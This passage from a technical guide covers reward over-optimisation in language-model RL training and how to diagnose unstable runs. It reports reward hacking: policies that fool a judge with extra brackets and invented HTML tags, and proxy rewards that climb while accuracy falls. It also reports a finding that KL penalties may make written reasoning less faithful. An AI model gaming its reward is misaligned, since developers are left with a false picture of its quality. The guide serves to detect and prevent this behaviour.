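| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case score | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret-based bonus | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, and optimising the worst-case score did worst. The worst-case method assumes that the scores for each prompt could be wrong by a total of δ points. The most damaging error would overrate the policy's most common response by all δ points, so the method maximises the average score minus δ times that response's probability. In the running example with δ = 3, it gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each, even though C scores 2 points higher.

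Wang and colleagues instead minimise worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward under the same altered scores. Their policy gives B a probability of 1/6 and C 5/6, so it relies more on the reward model's ranking. This is the better choice if C really is worth 3, but if C is worth only 0.5, the worst-case method earns more true reward, 0.75 against 0.58. So pessimism is most useful when the reward model's ranking is poor.

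In practice, the regret method adds a bonus to responses that have high scores but low probabilities, and δ grows with drift. The extra computation is negligible. However, a simpler version of the bonus reached only 1.17. The developers also tuned the method's settings using a stronger reward model, so someone without one may not get the same benefit.

### Capping or reshaping the score

A cap treats all scores above some level as equal. Suppose C is worth 0.5 and the developer caps scores at 1. B and C then keep their base ratio of 4 to 1. At β = 1 the true reward is 0.66, compared with 0.58 without the cap. Lowering β further raises it towards 0.90, whereas without the cap it would fall. But if C really is worth 3, the cap limits the true reward to 1.4, while always answering C would earn 3.

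Capping the reward takes negligible computation, but choosing the level of the cap is difficult. It should be roughly where higher scores stop indicating better responses, which a developer can estimate by asking people to rate responses from several score ranges. A cap does not correct the learned reward's mistakes at scores below it.

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, but the policy may then exploit a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty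 changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty seems to be the cause. The result held across four seeds per setting.

Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss this problem. A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on length in a fixed set of responses, then removes that dependence. The corrected model necessarily looks unbiased on that set, but the trained policy writes different text. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the true reward of every response is known. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to tell which had happened.

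They recommend testing each correction on responses from at least two reference policies, after best-of-n selection or further training. The developer should measure length, expressed confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

### Charging more for rare responses

A KL penalty is β times the log of the ratio between a response's new and original probabilities, while a χ² penalty is β times the ratio itself. The penalty for making a response ten times as likely is 2.3β under KL and 10β under χ². For a response made a thousand times as likely, the penalties are 6.9β and 1,000β. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under KL can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), but the optimal policy under χ² can multiply it by only about 1 + R/β. For R = 3 and β = 0.5, those limits are 403 and 7.

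The higher price reflects how little the reward model knows about rare responses. If its errors on the base policy's responses have a mean square of m, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √( m × (average of π(y)/π_base(y) over samples from π) )

The average on the right is the χ² divergence plus 1. The mean square error alone is not enough to give a comparable guarantee for KL divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold reduced the KL divergence needed for the same gain almost to zero, but it increased the χ² divergence of those policies from about 10,000 to 10 million. A χ² penalty therefore prevents that failure, provided the errors have finite variance.

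Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with

z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y)

χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can push a probability to exactly zero, which breaks DPO's derivation. It also caps the difference between the two responses' terms.

If C's true reward is only 0.5 in the running example, the best true reward under a KL penalty is 0.58. With χPO's combined penalty, the best is 0.67, at β = 1/3. The benefit depends on the overrated response being rare. If C's true reward were 3, as scored, the penalty would limit the probability of a good response.

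Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well, while the usual guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy DPO could learn. Their bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is 403 for R = 3, so it is of little use for estimating how much data a real run needs. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

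Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty by a different route. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards correlate under the base policy. Scale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one there, and call their correlation ρ. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to that error gives

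true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ) / ρ

For a proxy gain of 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the true reward must improve as long as the χ² divergence is below 11. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 5.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the χ² divergence between a policy and a reference policy, measured over the situations they reach as well as the actions they take. The penalty therefore includes differences in later situations that result from earlier actions. Estimating this divergence requires training another network. In four settings, including RLHF and a traffic simulator, policies trained with χ² penalties often earned more true reward than those trained with KL penalties, and the results were less sensitive to the penalty coefficient.

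The penalty is hard to use in practice with long responses. A log-ratio of 10 gives a ratio of about 22,000, so a few responses can dominate the average.

### Weighting preference pairs in DPO

Importance-weighted DPO keeps the ordinary log-ratio but multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability of writing both responses to the reference policy's. Nguyen and colleagues cap this weight to stop a few pairs from dominating, and a cap of about 2.7 worked best in their tests. The method adds little computation because DPO already calculates these probabilities.

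The weight also works as a form of early stopping. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, so the weights shrink and training slows. In the earlier table of DPO examples, the pair with log-ratios of −10 and −40 would have a weight of e⁻⁵⁰. Even the pair with log-ratios of 10 and −20, where training had the intended effect, would have a weight of only 0.00005.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two passes over the data. At β = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Importance-weighted DPO stopped drifting at about 30 nats and kept its quality, and χPO also avoided the decline. At β = 0.1, importance-weighted DPO drifted further than the others but produced better summaries.

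The results on dialogue were mixed:

| Method | Helpful and Harmless, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Importance weighting beat DPO on all three tests, though narrowly on the last two, while χPO beat DPO on only one. Reweighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks, so a developer still needs to read what the trained policy writes.

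### Cautious offline training before an online stage

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that training more cautiously with DPO first made later training on a reward model less safe. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β (higher values are more cautious), then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

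This is weak evidence. Three values have a one-in-six chance of falling in that order at random, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The online KL penalty also increased with the DPO β, so the runs differed in both stages.

The measure is unreliable. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeds the scaled accuracy. In the low-β run, the difference reached −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy was zero or close to it. Any correct answer would then make the difference hugely negative, and the measure counts negative values as zero. The run could therefore look safe for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

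The study by Sahoo and colleagues gives no good reason to lower β in DPO. They suggest that a high β makes the policy less varied and easier to push into the reward model's errors, but variety was almost the same in all three DPO models, and the proof in their appendix shows that a higher β should increase it. Monitoring the online stage is still sensible, however cautious the first stage was.

### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

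Gradient regularisation changes the update instead of the reward or the drift measure. It subtracts a multiple of the reward gradient's squared length from the objective. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the network's weights hardly change the reward.

In their 2026 paper, Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models are more accurate in flat regions, where small changes to the language model's weights hardly affect the reward. Small changes to the responses shouldn't affect the reward much there either, so these regions contain fewer pairs of nearly identical responses with very different scores. If true quality also changes smoothly, the reward model must be wrong about at least one response in each such pair.

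The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, as in robot control, but text has no obvious measure of distance, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The reward model can also be wrong in flat regions. If it steadily overrates longer answers, for example, there may be no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

To apply the penalty, the learner computes a gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. These extra steps raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

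The table compares the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The chat rows show win rates judged by GPT-4.1 nano. The maths rows show true accuracy on GSM8K after training against a small language model that acted as judge.

| Task and policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
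| Chat, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Chat, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Maths, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Maths, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The maths results are the most convincing, because a program can check the answers. Although the judge had the correct answer, policies trained without regularisation learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as this happened, so a rise may be a useful warning sign. The chat gains are smaller, and none of these policies had more than 3 billion parameters.

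Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to lowering the penalty's coefficient, β. The same is true of online AWR's moving anchor. In practice, lowering β did not match the effect of resets on Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, because the gradient norm falls only after the reward has stopped rising.

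On Reddit summaries, resets raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B but barely changed it for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). Resets need many more gradient steps. They also remove the limit on total drift, so a developer who uses them should keep measuring drift from the original base policy and compare responses after every reset.

A method that replaces the KL penalty may have another advantage. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a preliminary finding that KL penalties can make a model's written reasoning less faithful.

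### Early stopping with a separate judge

The simplest safeguard is to save checkpoints and keep the one whose responses a separate judge scores highest. The judge should differ from the reward model in training data as well as size, or it may make the same errors.

Gao and colleagues found that early stopping could match a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues' chat experiments suggest that early stopping isn't always enough. All their runs used it, yet the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing without regularisation, and a KL penalty improved the result at every model size. GPT-4.1 nano judged the results and also supplied the preference labels, so it was not fully independent.

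When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner will appear about 2.4 points better than it is, on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts, preferably with human raters.

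## Finding the cause of an unstable run

Early stopping preserves the best checkpoint from a run that goes wrong, but the next run may fail in the same way unless the developer finds the cause. When the reward falls partway through training, the cause may be the drift penalty, the critic, a loss of variety in the model's outputs, old samples, or a numerical difference between two pieces of software. Each needs a different fix, and a plot of the reward alone rarely shows which one is responsible.

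### What to log

A useful log has these curves:

- the proxy reward before any drift penalty, with the penalty (β × KL) as a separate curve
- a held-out judge's score for saved checkpoints
- KL divergence from the reference policy
- KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer (the policy as the training software computes it)
- entropy, the average of −log π over the policy's next-token choices, which is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 nats for an even choice between two tokens
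- the gradient norm, before any limit on its size
- the share of tokens that the clip affects
- critic error, as *explained variance*: 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the returns
- response length, and the share of responses that reach the length limit

The judge's score is the only one of these that measures over-optimisation directly. A policy can exploit a reward model while every other curve stays smooth. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A run can also be unstable without being over-optimised. In most of the collapses described below, a program checked the answers, so the reward was accurate and the problem was in the optimisation.

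A jump in the gradient norm isn't enough to identify the cause of an unstable run. It can follow a numerical fault, but Ackermann and colleagues also saw the norm rise as policies learned to fool a judge.

### When the penalty outweighs the reward

A growing drift penalty may explain why PPO's reward dropped in the APA tests. When the penalty is the cause, the raw score and the drift from the reference typically fall together, often after an adaptive controller has raised β. If the score falls while drift keeps rising, the cause is probably something else.

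To test whether the change in β caused the drop, the developer can restart from a checkpoint well before it and hold β at its earlier value. If the drop disappears, a fixed β or a slower controller should solve the problem. The penalty can also be faulty at any size. For example, using the k3 estimator in the reward made Shah and colleagues' runs collapse.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that replayed old responses are already far from the reference, so penalising them suppresses useful learning. It recommends switching off the penalty and limiting advantages to a magnitude of 0.2 instead of the usual 20. With a learned reward, however, discarding the oldest samples is a safer first step than removing the penalty.

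### When the critic is wrong

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts every return exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. If the returns have a variance of 1 and the critic's errors have a variance of 1.2, the explained variance is −0.2. Low values are normal at the start of a run, but a later fall towards zero, shortly before the reward drops, is more suspicious.

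The developer can check the critic directly by sampling several responses to each prompt and seeing whether the critic's advantages rank them roughly as RLOO's do. The developer can also rerun a short stretch with λ = 1, where the critic's errors add noise but no bias. If either check suggests that the critic is the cause, the developer can keep the higher λ, train the critic for longer before updating the policy, or stop using the critic.

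Few published studies measure this failure. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, left critics out of their study because they found reliable ones "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain at scale. This reflects the experience of a team at Alibaba that trains the Qwen models, rather than an experimental result.

### Two sets of probabilities from the same weights

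Generation software such as vLLM and training software such as FSDP can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order.

The differences compound because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the two log-probabilities differ at each token by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 1% in probability), the sum of the errors over T tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √T. The last column shows the effective share of samples if the learner corrects each response by its exact probability ratio.

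| Response length (tokens) | Standard deviation of total log-ratio | Ratio at one standard deviation | Effective share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 32,000 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 4% |

Errors in a consistent direction add up much faster. A gap of 0.001 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is a ratio of about 22,000.

This mismatch alone can make a run collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The runs differed only in the generation program. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280,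 while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753.

The usual KL curve can miss a mismatch between the generation and training software, because many systems recompute the sampler's probabilities with the training software, which removes the mismatch from the logged ratio. In a GRPO run that did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed nearly flat. The gradient norm spiked only later. The log should therefore use the probabilities that the generation software recorded when it chose each token.

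Qi, Liu and colleagues (*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, 2025) found that this gap grew before each collapse they observed, so a growing gap may be an early warning. The largest gap in a batch is worth logging as well as the average, because a few tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other.

### Reducing the mismatch

Qi and colleagues trace most of the problem to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older format. Using FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

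The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths questions that it initially solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should bring it close to 100%. The ranges in the table cover two training frameworks.

| Method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73–84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token ratios, BF16 | 82–88% | collapsed |
| GRPO without responses that have large ratios, BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
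| Plain policy gradient with ratios, FP16 | 99% | stable |

The two GRPO corrections increased training compute by about 25%, while FP16 did not slow training. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of values than BF16, so very large models may overflow it. Generating text in 32-bit precision also stabilised BF16 training, but generation took nearly three times as long.

MoE models are more vulnerable because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different expert sub-networks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the errors stayed small in an ordinary dense model but had a heavy tail in an MoE model. Multiplying each token's gradient by its exact ratio corrects the mismatch in theory, but on their trained MoE model, the bound on the gradient's error was over 20 times higher with this correction than without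 it.

A cap on the ratio reduces this noise, but a fixed cap mostly affects tokens the policy was unsure about. If the programs' log-odds for a token differ by 1, the ratio can be 2.5 when the token's probability is 0.1, but only 1.02 when it is 0.99. Yu and colleagues therefore tighten the cap as the probability rises. This gave the best average score over five maths benchmarks on all three MoE models they tested.

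Another option is to cap token ratios and also discard responses with a large total mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, this combination came close to matching the exact engine.

Nearly all this evidence comes from maths training with long responses. Mismatch doesn't depend on how a response gets its reward, so it can affect RLHF too, but it compounds over fewer tokens in a 200-token chat reply.

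### Stale samples and GSPO

Staleness is the other reason why the sampler and the trainer differ. Zheng and colleagues separate the two by splitting each token's ratio:

π_now / π_sampler = (π_old / π_sampler) × (π_now / π_old)

Here π_sampler is the probability that the generation software recorded, and π_old is the probability that the training software computes with the same weights. The first factor is the mismatch and the second is staleness. On the first gradient step after the programs synchronise their weights, the second factor is 1, so any gap must come from mismatch. If the gap grows over later steps, the growth comes from staleness.

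Zheng and colleagues tested both on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, generating text in 8-bit precision to make the mismatch severe. With one step per batch, a plain policy gradient with capped token ratios was the most stable method. Without the ratios, training collapsed quickly and entropy fell sharply, so falling entropy can be a symptom of mismatch.

Runs with two or four steps per batch collapsed early unless they used both clipping and *routing replay*, which makes the trainer reuse the experts chosen earlier for each token. Replaying the training software's choices worked better with two steps, but with four or eight, the trainer had to replay the generation software's choices.

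The simplest remedy for staleness is to take fewer steps per batch or synchronise more often. Another option is a squared-error loss, which Ritter and colleagues used to train with a lag of about 400 updates.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) changes the clip instead. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace GRPO's separate token ratios with one ratio per response:

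s(y) = ( π(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/T)

GSPO clips whole responses, using the geometric mean of each response's T token ratios. In the published run, the clipping range was only 0.9997 to 1.0004. The upper limit allows the total probability of a 1,000-token response to rise by about 49%, and that of a 10,000-token response to rise 55-fold.

GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model stably without routing replay and learned faster than GRPO, even though about 10% of the active experts changed with each update. It also clipped roughly 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, so it is better to compare a run's clipped share with its own earlier values than with another method's. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found almost the same learning curves when GSPO kept its clip but no longer used the ratio as a weight, so the clip probably explains most of GSPO's performance.

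The GSPO paper calls GRPO's token ratios a misuse of importance sampling, but the later Qwen study uses them successfully. That study justifies them by approximating the product of the ratios as 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If the ratio is 1.0001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. If it is 1.002, the product is 7.4 and the approximation is only 3.0. So token ratios are reasonable while the two policies are very close, and GSPO is more useful when they aren't.

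Acting quickly matters in either case. Zheng and colleagues report in the GSPO paper that they could not reverse some collapses, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings.

### When entropy falls

As entropy falls, a policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, so group methods such as GRPO have less contrast to learn from. *DAPO* (2025) reports this in a GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter model and attributes the fall in entropy to the upper clip limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. A token at 0.9 is never clipped by this limit, because its probability would have to pass 1.08 and cannot exceed 1.

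That is why DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28. Other experiments support this diagnosis. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a higher upper limit helped retain entropy in prolonged training.

DAPO's changes together raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30 to 50:

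| Change, added in this order | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| Penalise responses gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The last change brought the largest gain, though the order may have affected the size of each step. That change doesn't transfer directly to training with a reward model, because reward model scores rarely tie. A developer could instead skip prompts whose scores differ by less than the reward model's typical error.

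Entropy can also rise too much. In the DAPO experiments, GRPO's division by response length made entropy and length rise together. Weighting all tokens equally made the growth in length healthier.

A fall in entropy isn't always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two Qwen2.5 models, with one run each. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems. Wrong answers generally had higher token entropy than correct ones, so average entropy can fall because the policy makes fewer mistakes. For example, if wrong answers average 0.5 nats and correct ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% cuts the average from 0.42 to 0.34. Logging entropy separately for good and bad responses shows whether this is happening.

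In another of their runs, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses were reaching the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. That failure is easier to identify from response length and format than from entropy.

If good responses are losing variety, the developer can raise the upper clip limit or add an entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive bonus meant to keep entropy above a threshold, such as the starting model's value (0.37 nats in that case).

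### From symptom to remedy

Several causes can act at once. Mismatch is worth checking first, because the check needs only one batch and mismatch can also cause entropy to fall.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score and drift from the reference fall together | Drift penalty outweighs reward | Plot β × KL; rerun with β fixed | Fixed β or slower controller |
| Explained variance falls to zero or below | Poor critic | Compare its advantages with RLOO's | Higher λ, more critic training, or no critic |
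| Sampler and trainer differ on the first step after synchronising | Numerical mismatch | Compare both programs' probabilities for the same weights | FP16, or capped ratios plus response filtering |
| Ratios and clipped share grow within each batch | Stale samples | Rerun with one step per batch | Fewer steps, more frequent synchronising, or GSPO; routing replay for MoE models |
| Entropy falls and good responses become alike | Loss of variety | Rule out mismatch; split entropy by quality | Higher upper clip limit or entropy bonus |
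| Entropy and length climb together | Long, poor responses get too little weight | Read the longest responses | Equal token weights, gradual length penalty |
| Proxy reward rises while the judge's score falls | Over-optimisation | Read the highest-scoring responses | Earlier checkpoint, better reward model |
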